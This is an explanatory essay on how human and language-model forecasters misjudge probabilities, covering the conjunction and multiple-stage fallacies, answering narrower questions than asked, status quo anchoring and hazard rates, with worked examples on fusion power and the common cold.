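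Students, children, experts and people with statistical training have all made this mistake, according to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018). The usual explanation is that people judge how well a description fits Linda instead of how probable it is. Another is that they understand "probability" or "and" differently from the experimenters. Paying participants reduced the error in one study, but in another, neither money nor feedback helped unless the researchers simplified the problem.

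Forecasters can easily make the same mistake with technology questions. "A breakthrough in magnets leads investors to fund ten fusion plants, and one supplies a grid before 2037" can sound more convincing than "a fusion plant supplies a grid before 2037", although it must be less likely. Splitting the story into steps is a good way to prevent this, because it makes the forecaster notice how many things have to happen.

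The Linda puzzle is a poor test of language models because their training data contain many discussions of it. In an informal trial described in *What's the Problem, Linda?* (2023), researchers renamed Linda "Marta" and made her 33. ChatGPT recognized the trick and explained it as accurately as a textbook would, and the researchers wondered whether it had reasoned or imitated. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024), by other researchers, changes the puzzle more heavily, replacing Linda with Bob, a keen environmentalist who may work for a renewable energy company.

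*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes an easy version of the Linda problem. The description states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in that movement. The answer is in the description, but the paper presents the solution from OpenAI's o1 as an example of "reasoning delirium". A model that recognizes a famous puzzle may be solving the version it remembers instead of the one it was given.

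### Whether probabilities for parts and wholes add up

Better tests use events that a model has not seen in a textbook. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) checked models' answers against identities from probability theory and found systematic deviations like those in human judgments. Two studies from autumn 2026 show how much newer models have improved.

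Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records, such as a fault inspection log or the track records of several news sources. In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability of a claim, the probability of some hidden fact, and the probability of the claim if the hidden fact was true or false. The answers should satisfy

P(claim) = P(fact) × P(claim if fact) + P(no fact) × P(claim if no fact)

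When the hidden fact is itself one part of the claim, the last term is zero and the formula becomes the chain rule.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with direct answers that differed from the values implied by their other answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Models that reasoned longer were not more consistent. The two best models used 400 to 500 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900.

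Some items were claims with several linked parts, all of which had to be true. On one set of these, Haiku gave the whole claim a higher probability than its other answers implied, as the conjunction fallacy would predict, and DeepSeek did the same on another set. Gemini gave a lower probability than its other answers implied. If the other answers implied 20%, the average deviation would put Haiku at about 24% and Gemini at about 15%. Models therefore don't all err in the same direction, so a user can't apply one correction to all of them.

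Potash's items have exact correct answers, so the study also shows whether the direct answer or the one combined from parts was closer to the truth. In the 25 cases where Gemini's two answers differed greatly, the combined answer was closer 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the combined answer was worse on average. However, these were small puzzles with all the evidence supplied, and a ten-year question about technology would also require the model to find the right steps.

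In the other study, *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models to forecast how likely a share's return was to fall in various ranges. In one especially inconsistent case, a model gave 40% to one range, 38% to the next, and 82% to the two together. Like Paleka and colleagues, Andrews and Sarkar measure inconsistency as a guaranteed betting profit, but on a different scale. Their measure equals the largest change any single probability would need if all of them were adjusted as little as possible to make them consistent. In this case it is 0.011, or about one percentage point.

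The most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average inconsistency of 0.002 on next-day forecasts, and the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, or about 20 percentage points. Adding questions about two shares moving together raised GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency by 0.0024 on average. This increase is statistically clear, but at about a quarter of a percentage point it would hardly matter to anyone using the forecast.

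Andrews and Sarkar also asked the model about a share's return on a single day two, five and ten years later. The average inconsistencies were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, about four times the next-day figure but no higher at ten years than at two. This is a rare long-horizon result, though it concerns share prices rather than a chain of events. The inconsistency on next-day questions almost disappeared when the model answered all 14 in one prompt. Asking about each step of an invention in a separate conversation therefore makes it harder for the model to keep its answers consistent.

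The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports median forecasts from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The models gave a 1.1% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2030, and a 0.47% chance that AI would cause one. The figures were 8.5% and 6% for 2050, and 19% and 12.3% for 2100. Because the AI-caused catastrophe is always rated less likely than a catastrophe from any cause, the published medians don't contain the conjunction fallacy, though they could hide an error by one model.

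de Neufville writes that forecasting agents "now understand probabilities add to 100%". For simple checks of this kind, Potash's results agree, since nearly all the models passed them. The remaining failures came when a model had to reason through something it could not observe directly, which is also what a forecaster must do when imagining a future in which the first three obstacles have gone.

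### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50% chance. Multiplying these chances gives 1.6%, and Silver's forecast was 2%. Trump won the nomination. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky used this forecast to argue against the method of multiplying the probabilities of stages.

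Trump's win alone would be weak evidence, but Yudkowsky had a stronger argument. When he wrote, Trump had passed four of the six stages, so Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. The prediction market price was 74%, which is consistent with a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning at the convention. Few people would have given such high numbers in August 2015, even as conditional probabilities.

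Yudkowsky attributes low estimates to the faults already described (using today's probabilities in place of conditional ones, and omitting alternatives) and to two psychological tendencies. People find it hard to update far enough on a success they only imagine. They also prefer probabilities in the middle of the range, so a skeptic can push the estimate for any event toward zero by adding more stages. If each of ten steps has a true conditional probability of 95%, all ten succeed about 60% of the time, but a cautious forecaster who says 85% for each step gets about 20%.

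This should especially concern people who use LLM forecasters. If a model hedged on each of five steps as Alur and colleagues describe, giving 60% instead of 85%, the combined probability would fall from 44% to 8%. Correcting for hedging only in the final number would increase the error, because it would push 8% closer to zero. Hedging also raises the probability of a step that is truly unlikely, so the combined probability could be too high if one step is very hard. The evidence of hedging comes from single questions with short horizons, not from steps toward an invention.

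Yudkowsky writes that he has never used this style of reasoning and advises others not to. Several readers thought he had gone too far. One had forecast for the Good Judgment Project, the research team whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, and recalled the method as one its top forecasters "would use all the time." That is one person's memory, but it fits what forecasters write about their own work.

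In his essay, Yudkowsky most harshly criticized a list by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of about thirty things that could go wrong with cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival. Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), calls what Yudkowsky describes "a way to screw up predictive modeling". That description is fair, because the errors are real but a forecaster can break a question into steps without making them. Kaufman had already revised his model after earlier criticism, dropping steps that were very likely to succeed and most of the probability he had set aside for unnamed failures.

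A commenter who partly defended Yudkowsky showed how difficult proper conditioning is. Kaufman's estimates implied only about a 3% chance that a body would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, something must have gone surprisingly well. Perhaps cryonics had become large and successful, which would also reduce most of the later risks. To get the right answer, Kaufman would have had to reconsider every later estimate in light of that surprise, which is very hard to do for thirty steps.

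The most useful defense of decomposition is Hickman's *How Not To Predict The Future* (2024), which also admits how badly the method can go wrong. Hickman estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 in two ways, getting 16.1% with six steps taken from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and 1.7% with a colleague's four factors (motive, means, opportunity, and all three coming together). Both lists seemed plausible, and the same person supplied all the probabilities. Hickman still recommends decomposition because it disciplines intuition and shows where two people disagree, but advises trying several decompositions, averaging them with more weight on the more sensible ones, and then heeding any feeling that the result is wrong.

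Averaging the two estimates only partly resolves the disagreement, because the result depends on the type of mean. The ordinary mean of 16.1% and 1.7% is 8.9%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 5.2%. The ninefold gap between two reasonable lists shows how uncertain a single product is, which readers can't see when a model gives only one list.

Adding up the probabilities of different routes to an outcome can also mislead. In September 2022, Hickman forecast whether Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year by listing ways he might lose the post, from death to retirement. Each was unlikely, but together they left only a 72% chance that he would stay. The crowd's forecast was 94%, and he stayed. Forecasters can easily think of more routes but find it hard to give each one a small enough probability. A forecaster who adds routes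 to correct for a long list of steps can therefore end up with a probability that is too high.

Forecasters can check a product of probabilities by dividing it by one of its factors. Carlsmith first put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, with a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by 2070. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about 8%, so he was implicitly 92% confident that things would go well once such systems existed. Hickman recounts that Carlsmith decided he did not expect to feel that confident when facing such a machine, and revised his estimate. In the fusion example, dividing 17% by the 70% for the first step gives a 24% chance that a working reactor would lead to a plant. A forecaster who believes that it probably would should see that 17% is too low.

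### Conditional and combined questions

Decomposition is only as good as the forecaster's conditional probabilities, which have been a weak point for models. Of the four coherence checks described earlier, the condition check was the one GPT-4o failed most often. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions, around late 2025, the models didn't seem to fully understand what a conditional question was.

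Models have improved since then, but nobody has published a good measure of how much. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual progress. They would not guess whether models were now better at conditional questions than an average smart person, though they thought top superforecasters were still better than models. They expected results from a new benchmark within a few months.

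One likely source of error is confusing a condition with a cause. In Alexander's example, a party may win an election because the economy is already bad, so its victory can raise the probability of a bad economy next year without causing one. The chain rule needs the full conditional probability, including whatever the earlier event reveals. If investors pay for a fusion plant, their money may do little to persuade regulators, but it suggests that the design is sound and that people who studied the plans expect approval. A model that accounts only for the effects of the funding will underestimate the probability of approval.

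Current models do adjust their forecasts when given a condition. In the catastrophe forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute asked each model to assume that AI capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of its own expectations. The estimated risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. An increase makes sense, but there is no outcome to check its size against.

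Language models did poorly on combined questions in early tests. In the first round of ForecastBench in 2024, half of the 1,000 questions for models were combinations. Karger and colleagues made these by pairing ordinary questions, and asked for the probability of each combination of yes and no. Some pairs were nearly unrelated, while others, such as a record high for US shares and a US recession, were closely linked. The people in the study forecast only the separate questions, so the researchers multiplied those probabilities as if the events were independent.

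Even so, people did much better than the models. With combinations included, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.076, the general public 0.096, and the best model, GPT-4o, 0.130. The gap between superforecasters and the best model was 0.054, about twice the 0.026 gap on ordinary questions alone. The assumption of independence, then, was not the main problem for the models of 2024, and mechanically multiplying good forecasts worked far better than the models' own attempts to combine probabilities. The scored questions resolved within 180 days and few were about technology, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra would handle a list of steps toward fusion.

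### The common cold forecast

A forecast from July 2026 shows how these problems can appear. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander asked a system from FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes, it answered 7%, citing 212 sources. A system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she interpreted the question's ambiguous wording.

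The question came from the launch of Intercept, a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. FutureSearch described a "conjunctive chain of requirements" and listed four: overcoming the biology of more than 200 viruses, keeping to Intercept's timeline and budget, persuading people to use the products, and measuring the result. It gave no probability for any of them. If the system had multiplied four equal chances to reach 7%, each would have been about 51%. If two of the steps were unnecessary, removing them would raise the answer to 26%, so it matters whether all four are necessary.

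The rationale calls Intercept's $500 million budget far too little for the task, but Intercept's founders say in *Ending respiratory infections* (Ransohoff, Petty and Sok, 2026) that the money is meant to "catalyze" new products. Drug companies, governments and other investors could pay for trials and manufacturing. A product unrelated to Intercept could also halve colds. The project's timeline is still useful evidence about how quickly anyone could succeed, but a missed deadline at one organization would not settle the question.

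Measurement is harder to judge. The United States has no routine count of colds, and the pandemic distorted the years that would serve as a baseline. Measurement is a necessary step if the resolution criteria require an official statistic, but not if the question is about how often people fall ill, since colds could halve without anyone counting them. Either way, the relevant probability is that of measurement given that colds have halved. In that case a hugely successful product would exist, and its makers, insurers and health agencies would have strong reasons to measure its effect. A good national count should therefore be much more likely than it is under today's conditions.

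The biology is a real obstacle, but halving illness doesn't require stopping every virus. Intercept wants both drugs that protect against many viruses at once and devices that clean the air. Ransohoff and colleagues argue that neither would be enough alone, but their argument is about eliminating viruses. They want a drug that prevents at least 75% of symptomatic infections and that 60% of people take. Such a drug would cut illness by 45% (0.75 × 0.60), close to half, before any reduction in spread.

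Air cleaning could provide the rest of the reduction, or achieve much of it by itself. In the simplest standard model of a virus to which immunity fades, infections are proportional to 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is how many people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. Eliminating a virus with an *R* of 3 requires a 67% cut in transmission, but halving its infections requires only a 50% cut. For an *R* of 2, the figures are 50% and 33%. The drug and the air cleaner are therefore partly alternatives, and a forecaster who required both to succeed would be too pessimistic.

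Several of the steps are also correlated. A drug that works against many viruses with few doses and few side effects would be easier to approve, and people would be more willing to take it, so success with the biology should raise the chance of wide adoption. Faster AI-driven research could help with drug design, trials and manufacturing at once. According to the rationale, a halving by 2040 is an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", so it is unclear how much of the 7% comes from that possibility. If the chance of a halving is 7% without such acceleration and 25% with it, and the acceleration has a 20% chance, the total would be 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 25% = 10.6%.

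The 7% forecast may still be reasonable. Fifty years of work on cold vaccines have failed, an unproven product would have to reach most of the country within fourteen years, and people may not bother with a regular nasal spray to prevent a mild illness. A forecaster could reach 7% from those facts alone, and the system may have done so and written the list afterwards. The other two forecasts offer some support, but less than three independent opinions would, because all three forecasters could have drawn on the same public evidence and the same view of how slowly medicine advances.

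Dividing the overall probability by the probability of one step, as with Carlsmith's estimate, would test the number better than another overall forecast. Someone could ask FutureSearch's system for the probability that regulators will approve a drug against most cold viruses by 2034. If it gave 30%, its 7% forecast would imply at most a 23% chance that colds halve once such a drug exists, and less if some of the 7% came from air cleaning alone. They could then ask the system whether 23% is plausible, assuming the drug has been approved.

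## Answering a narrower question than the one asked

A forecaster can reason carefully and still give a bad probability by estimating the chance of a narrower event than the one asked about. Suppose a user asks a model whether one country will carry out any military strike on another. The model considers only an invasion, gives good reasons why one is unlikely, and answers 5%. But a single drone hitting an empty building would also count as a strike, and the 5% doesn't include that possibility.

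The error breaks a simple rule about subsets. If every outcome in A is also in B, then P(A) cannot exceed P(B), and the difference is the chance of the outcomes that are only in B:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B but not A)

Here B is everything that counts as a yes under the resolution criteria, and A is the narrower version the model has in mind. A model that makes this error reports P(A) as its forecast for B, so it leaves out the probability that B happens without A. If an invasion has a 5% chance, a limited strike without an invasion has a 20% chance, and either counts as a yes, the correct forecast is 25%, not 5%.

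An unnecessary step in a chain of probabilities also narrows a question by adding a requirement. In definition drift, by contrast, the model forecasts something unrelated to the question rather than one part of it.

### Three forecasts by Claude Opus 4.6

The three best-documented cases are in FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* (2026), a post by Dan Schwarz about an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. All involve short-term political questions about the last months of 2025, so they are only indirect evidence about technology forecasts.

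| Question | Forecast | Version the agent argued against | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the US carry out a confirmed drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela? | 15% | A large attack or invasion | A CIA drone hit an empty dock on December 24 |
| Will nuclear inspectors visit any Iranian facility other than Bushehr? | 7% | A return to the bombed enrichment sites | Inspectors visited undamaged facilities |
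| Will Israel and Lebanon announce direct talks? | 3% | Formal peace talks | Civilian envoys met at a UN base, with an American in the chair |

The agent assumed that the question was about the most extreme version of the outcome, which made its probabilities too low. This differs from "catastrophizing" in the usual sense, which means expecting the worst to happen.

The Iranian case is the best example of this error. The agent gathered evidence that Iran was ending its cooperation with inspectors, but the main dispute was about the bombed sites at Natanz and Fordow. The question also covered about thirteen facilities that the June 2025 attacks had not hit, and inspectors had been quietly visiting some of them since late August. Missing evidence may explain part of the mistake, since an agent that knew about these visits would have been very unlikely to forecast 7%.

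The Venezuelan case is weaker. The agent listed air defenses, opposition in Congress and a shortage of troops for an invasion, which mattered much less for a single drone. But it also considered a covert CIA operation and judged that this wouldn't involve a drone strike or airstrike. The question also required the strike to be confirmed, and governments often don't confirm covert ones. Schwarz accepts that the outcome was surprising, so 15% may have been only slightly too low.

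In the Lebanese case, the agent cited an article about American pressure for direct talks, then dismissed that route because one attempt had failed. It considered the milder outcome but gave it too little weight. Whether a meeting with an American chair counts as "direct bilateral negotiations" is also debatable. The question came from a system of LLM agents that both wrote and resolved questions, which Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. FutureSearch later removed questions with ambiguous criteria, but a careful person might still have read this one as strictly as the agent did.

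### How experts found the pattern

Liptay and colleagues had expert human forecasters review 130 of the agent's forecasts on their 1,417 questions. They chose about half for their Brier scores, which were the worst, and the rest because the agent had done much worse than a more accurate system on the same question. The experts thought most of the 130 were of high quality but found serious reasoning errors in 24, counting only errors that the agent repeated in a second run.

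One recurring error was to show that the most extreme version of an outcome was unlikely and then give too little weight to milder ones. Liptay and colleagues don't say how many of the 24 cases involved this error, and their two detailed case studies are about other errors. Experts noticed this pattern, but the audit doesn't show how common it is.

The experts knew the outcomes, so hindsight may have influenced their judgments. Liptay and colleagues respond with the comparison described earlier, arguing that where their more accurate system did much better, a better forecast was possible at the time.

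Hindsight still affects the comparison somewhat, because the outcome influenced which forecasts the experts read. If the agent had given a strike a 15% chance, the better system had given it 40%, and no strike had happened, the agent would have scored better and the experts would probably never have seen the case. Schwarz's post also doesn't give the better system's forecasts for the three questions in the table.

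FutureSearch reports that only 27.3% of the questions resolved yes. On most of the questions that resolved no, a model's habit of picturing the dramatic version of an event would go unnoticed, and might even improve its score. FutureSearch also reports that on its newer benchmark, most of Claude Opus 5's biggest wins over other models were correctly skeptical forecasts on questions with deadlines. Telling a model to raise all its probabilities would therefore be a poor correction. FutureSearch has published accuracy scores for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but not how often they narrow a question.

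### Whether models follow the subset rule

Models can follow the subset rule in a direct test and still narrow a question. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) used 50 items to test for the conjunction fallacy, which breaks the subset rule. Five models, including Opus 4.6, made the mistake on at most 10% of the items. Such a test states both events, but a forecaster asked only about a strike on Venezuela has to notice without help that an invasion is just one of the events that would count.

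A low number alone may not mean that a model has answered a narrower question. Cho and Koshiyama also asked models separately for the chances of success and failure in the same scenario. Opus 4.6's two answers added up to about 95% on average, whereas the total was above 100% for 14 of the 16 models in the main test. Opus 4.6 might therefore give a new technology a slightly low chance of success even when it has understood the question.

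An ordinary coherence check can miss the error too. If a model interprets "any strike" as "an invasion", it may give both a 5% probability. Equal probabilities satisfy the subset rule, so the answers pass the check. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) avoids this problem by counting ties as failures. GPT-4o gave a more specific version of a claim a lower probability in 66% of 100 pairs, and a more general version a higher probability in 74%. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and most of the claims were not forecasts.

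A better check is to ask about the milder outcomes separately. A model that gives 5% to any strike but 20% to a limited strike without an invasion has made a mistake. But separate answers also vary for other reasons. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation with a GPT-5.1 forecaster on recent ForecastBench questions, which resolved within months.

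One test used chains of questions in which each event implies the next. For example, winning an election by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%. On average, the narrower question's probability was too high by 1.9 percentage points, counting pairs in the right order as zero. Averaging ten runs cut this by about half, so much of it was random variation. The inconsistency was far larger for sets of outcomes where exactly one had to happen. Their probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the typical (root-mean-square) gap was 47 percentage points. A mismatch is therefore good evidence of narrowing only if it persists over repeated runs and the rationale discusses just the dramatic version.

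People make a related mistake. In *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates (1989) found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, as if they were averaging the two likelihoods. If an invasion has a 2% chance and a limited strike without one has a 30% chance, averaging gives 16%, but the chance of one or the other is 32%. A model that did the same would give too low a forecast even after considering the milder outcome, as the agent did with Lebanon.

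### A commercial fusion plant by 2040

This error is easy to make on technology questions because an invention can succeed to very different degrees. Suppose a user asks whether there will be a commercial fusion plant by the end of 2040. A loose version of the question requires only that a company sell some electricity from fusion to a customer. A strict version requires a plant to supply a grid with at least 100 megawatts for a full year. The chances below are made up, and each row is the furthest fusion gets by the deadline.

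| Furthest point reached | Chance | Loose wording | Strict wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion beats gas on price and utilities order dozens of plants | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| One 200-megawatt plant supplies a grid for a year, at a loss | 7% | Yes | Yes |
| A subsidized 50-megawatt plant supplies a grid for a few months | 10% | Yes | No |
| A small machine sells a few hours of power to a data center | 10% | Yes | No |
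| A reactor releases more energy than it uses, but nobody sells electricity from it | 40% | No | No |
| None of these | 30% | No | No |

The correct forecast is 30% for the loose wording and 10% for the strict one. A model that interprets "commercial" to mean that fusion competes with gas would forecast 3% for both. On the loose question, its expected Brier score would be 0.283, compared with 0.21 for the correct forecast and 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

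Real forecasts also vary with the wording. In September 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was October 2046 for the first yearly profit by a private fusion company, and July 2051 for fusion to provide 0.1% of the world's primary energy. Forecasters gave fusion a chance of just over 25% of reaching the 0.1% level by the end of 2040. Metaculus' *When will the first 100 Megawatt fusion-based electrical generation facility come into service?* (2016) had a median of October 2040 in a copy from December 2024, which implies a chance of just over 50% by the end of 2040. These forecasts come from people, not language models, and none has resolved.

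Comparing these questions doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because different people answer each one. The same September page gave a median of October 2043 for a reactor to release at least as much fusion energy as the electricity it draws. A plant that sends 100 megawatts to customers would normally have passed that point already, yet the median date for such a plant was three years earlier. The two groups made their forecasts nine months apart, and some forecasters may have thought the plant's own electricity use didn't matter.

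A series of small play-money markets with identical criteria but different deadlines gives a cleaner comparison. In *Will we get fusion reactors before 2040?*, traders gave a 71% chance that a reactor would run for 24 hours while producing at least as much electricity as it used. Traders in the 2034 market gave the same achievement a 42% chance. If a model pictured a more advanced machine that would arrive six years after the one in the question, it would give the 2040 question roughly the 2034 probability, and its forecast would be about 29 points too low.

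A model can also take a narrower question from its sources. The blog post *Plan To Build First Commercial Fusion Reactor* (2025) reports a company's plan to complete a reactor that produces net energy by the early 2030s. The next sentence calls a "working grid-scale fusion reactor" within ten years really optimistic. That may be a fair judgment of a grid-scale plant, but it is little evidence about a small machine that only just produces net energy. A model that quotes the skeptical sentence when asked only about net energy has answered a narrower question.

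### Strict readings and near misses

A narrow reading is correct when the resolution criteria require it. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", which could be about a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger. If the criteria require a paying passenger, a model should give a permit little weight. The guide advises users to copy the criteria word for word, because a summary can drop the details that decide close cases.

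Loose resolution criteria can still be strict on one point. Manifold's *When will nuclear fusion reactor be commercialized?* counts a reactor of any size, even one that produces no net energy, as long as using it makes economic sense for some purpose other than fusion research. A model would be right to rule out an experimental reactor, but it would be narrowing the question if it also required net energy.

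The reverse error is to count a near miss as a yes. In the table above, a model that counted any reactor with net energy would give the loose question a probability of 70%. Its expected Brier score would be 0.37, worse than the 0.283 for the model that forecast 3%. Prompting a model to think of milder outcomes could therefore make its forecasts worse unless the model also checks each outcome against the question's criteria.

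The Opus 4.6 agent briefly made the reverse error on a question about Nigerian university staff. The question was whether their union would declare a nationwide strike that began between October 15 and December 31, 2025, and lasted at least seven days. A strike had begun on October 13. In the research notes that Liptay and colleagues published, the agent first wrote that this strike already met the conditions for a yes. Two notes later it noted that the strike had started too early, and it then forecast whether a new one would follow.

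An analyst can tell these errors apart by listing borderline outcomes and asking the model which ones count before it gives a probability. If the model counts a small machine that sells power for a few hours, but its rationale only addresses competition with gas, it has narrowed the question. If it excludes the small machine and cites the clause that rules it out, its low forecast may be right.

Sometimes a question's criteria don't determine how it should resolve. In 2020, the Metaculus user Mati_Roy posted the question *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?*, and 138 people made forecasts. In December 2022, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced that it had achieved ignition. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" a few days later.

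## Staying too close to the present

Status quo anchoring means predicting a future too close to the present, even when a steady trend implies a larger change. Suppose the price of batteries has fallen by 10% a year for two decades. If the trend continues, batteries will cost 35% of today's price in ten years (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). A forecaster who allows for only half of that fall will expect 67%, and will greatly underestimate the chance that products needing batteries at half today's price become viable. Trends can also speed up or break, but this error occurs even when they continue unchanged.

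The present is often a good guide to the future. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* mentions experts who forecast slow-moving features of world politics 25 years ahead and got a good Brier score of 0.07. That evidence comes from humans and doesn't concern technology, but some technologies also change slowly, and a forecast of little change would be right for them.

A sound base rate, unlike status quo anchoring, measures how often things change in a given period. If 5% of technologies at a certain stage reach the market each year, a forecaster should be nearly sure that a particular one won't do so next year. A forecaster who is just as sure about the next ten years is wrongly applying a one-year rate to a decade.

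Copying a number from the prompt, such as a market price, is a different error from status quo anchoring. A model given the statement "the current record is 80%" may forecast 82% only because 80 appeared in the prompt. An analyst can test for copying by changing the number or removing it. If the forecast moves with the number, the model is copying. If the model still forecasts too little change without a number in the prompt, status quo anchoring is the better explanation.

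### Hazard rates and deadlines

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the chance that the event happens within *n* years is

P = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

because the event fails to happen only if it fails in every one of the *n* years. A hazard rate of 5% gives 40% over ten years. Adding up ten chances of 5% would give 50%, which is too high, because it counts chances in years after the event has already happened.

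| Yearly hazard rate | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 2% | 9.6% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

Reversing the formula gives the yearly rate that a forecast implies, which is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/*n*) for a forecast of P over *n* years. The 7% forecast for halving colds by 2040 covers fourteen years, so it implies about 0.5% a year. Many people who would accept 7% without much thought might hesitate to put the chance at only one in two hundred each year.

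Asking for forecasts at two deadlines reveals more than asking for one, because it shows how the chance per year changes. Suppose a model gives fusion a 10% chance of supplying a grid by 2031 and a 12% chance by 2036. The implied hazard rate is 2.1% a year until 2031 and 0.45% a year afterwards. The model has in effect forecast that the chance per year will fall almost fivefold as engineers gain experience, and its rationale should explain why. The play-money fusion markets described earlier look much more natural. Their prices of 42% for 2034 and 71% for 2040 imply that, if no reactor has met the criteria by the 2034 deadline, one has a 50% chance of doing so in the next six years (0.29 / 0.58), or about 11% a year.

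### When a constant hazard rate misleads

A technology that takes years to build has a hazard rate near zero for those years. Suppose no fusion plant can open before 2033 because of construction time, and the hazard rate is 10% a year from then on. The chance that a plant has opened is zero by the end of 2031, 34% by the end of 2036 and 61% by the end of 2041. A forecaster who knew only the 34% and assumed a constant rate would get 19% for 2031 and 47% for 2041, which is too high for the early deadline and too low for the late one.

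The common cold forecast has the same feature. A drug that nobody has invented needs years of trials before most Americans can take it. If a halving is impossible before 2035, all of the 7% falls in the last six years, and the implied annual rate in those years is 1.2%, which is still low but more than twice the 0.5% average.

Hazard rates can also fall for a good reason. Suppose a forecaster thinks an invention is equally likely to be impossible or to have a hazard rate of 10% a year. The invention then has a 33% chance of arriving within ten years and a 44% chance within twenty. With a constant hazard rate, a 33% chance in the first decade would imply 55% by the end of the second. The 44% figure is correct because ten years of failure would be evidence that the invention is impossible. A forecast that rises slowly with the deadline is therefore evidence of an error only if the rationale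 includes no doubt about whether the invention is possible.

### Whether models' forecasts grow with the deadline

The simplest test is to ask a model the same question with several deadlines. A model that treats "by 2036" as "in 2036" will barely raise its forecast for a later date, so the wording matters. Paleka and colleagues' instructions for writing questions define "by" a month as any time from now until that month, and "in" a month as that month alone.

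The catastrophe forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute pass a rough version of this test. The models' median forecasts for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity imply hazard rates of about 0.3% a year until 2030, 0.4% from then until 2050 and 0.2% after that, so the models didn't just repeat a short-term number for the distant dates. These forecasts are long-horizon evidence from current models, but they concern catastrophes rather than technology in general.

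Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models to forecast the best score any AI system would have on four measures of AI ability in October 2026, April 2027 and October 2027. Most forecasts rose with the date. But DeepSeek R1 expected the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, to be 64% in April 2027 and 62% six months later, which is impossible because a record cannot fall. Four of the 24 sets of three forecasts contain a fall, all from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20B. Random variation between separate answers could cause falls this small, and the newest model, GPT-5.4, forecast none.

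Two other studies look at how models handle time without asking for forecasts. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models a deadline and a choice between a short-term and a long-term option. It reports that Claude models chose the long-term option at most 3% of the time for every horizon under ten years, and 99% at ten years. These choices were mostly right by the study's standard, which favors the short-term option up to five years and the long-term one from ten. But the sudden jump is worrying, because it fits a fixed rule that anything under ten years is short-term. A forecaster with such a rule would give a nine-year question nearly the same probability as a two-year one.

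*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) examined the internal states of seven models and found that they encode time horizons on a roughly logarithmic scale, where the step from one year to ten is as large as the step from ten to a hundred. When an event's hazard rate is low and constant, its probability grows almost in proportion to time, so a forecast that followed a logarithmic scale would rise too slowly at long horizons. The finding does not establish whether models' forecasts have this error, because a model can encode time logarithmically and still calculate correctly.

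### The CUSP study

Wu and colleagues' main experiment provides the largest body of evidence that models predict advances will come later than they do. Their test set, CUSP, contains 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026 in eight disciplines. Half of the results are in biology or AI. Most come from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the rest from lists of popular AI papers and from AI leaderboards. GPT-4o wrote 23,771 questions from summaries of the results, and Grok-3 removed faulty ones, leaving 17,429.

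There are four tasks:

- **Occurrence.** Will a method achieve a stated result by a stated month? Some questions describe the real result, and others describe an altered version that the paper did not report.
- **Mechanism.** Which of four technical approaches is most likely to achieve the result?
- **Design.** Propose a method that could solve the problem.
- **Date.** In which month will the result appear?

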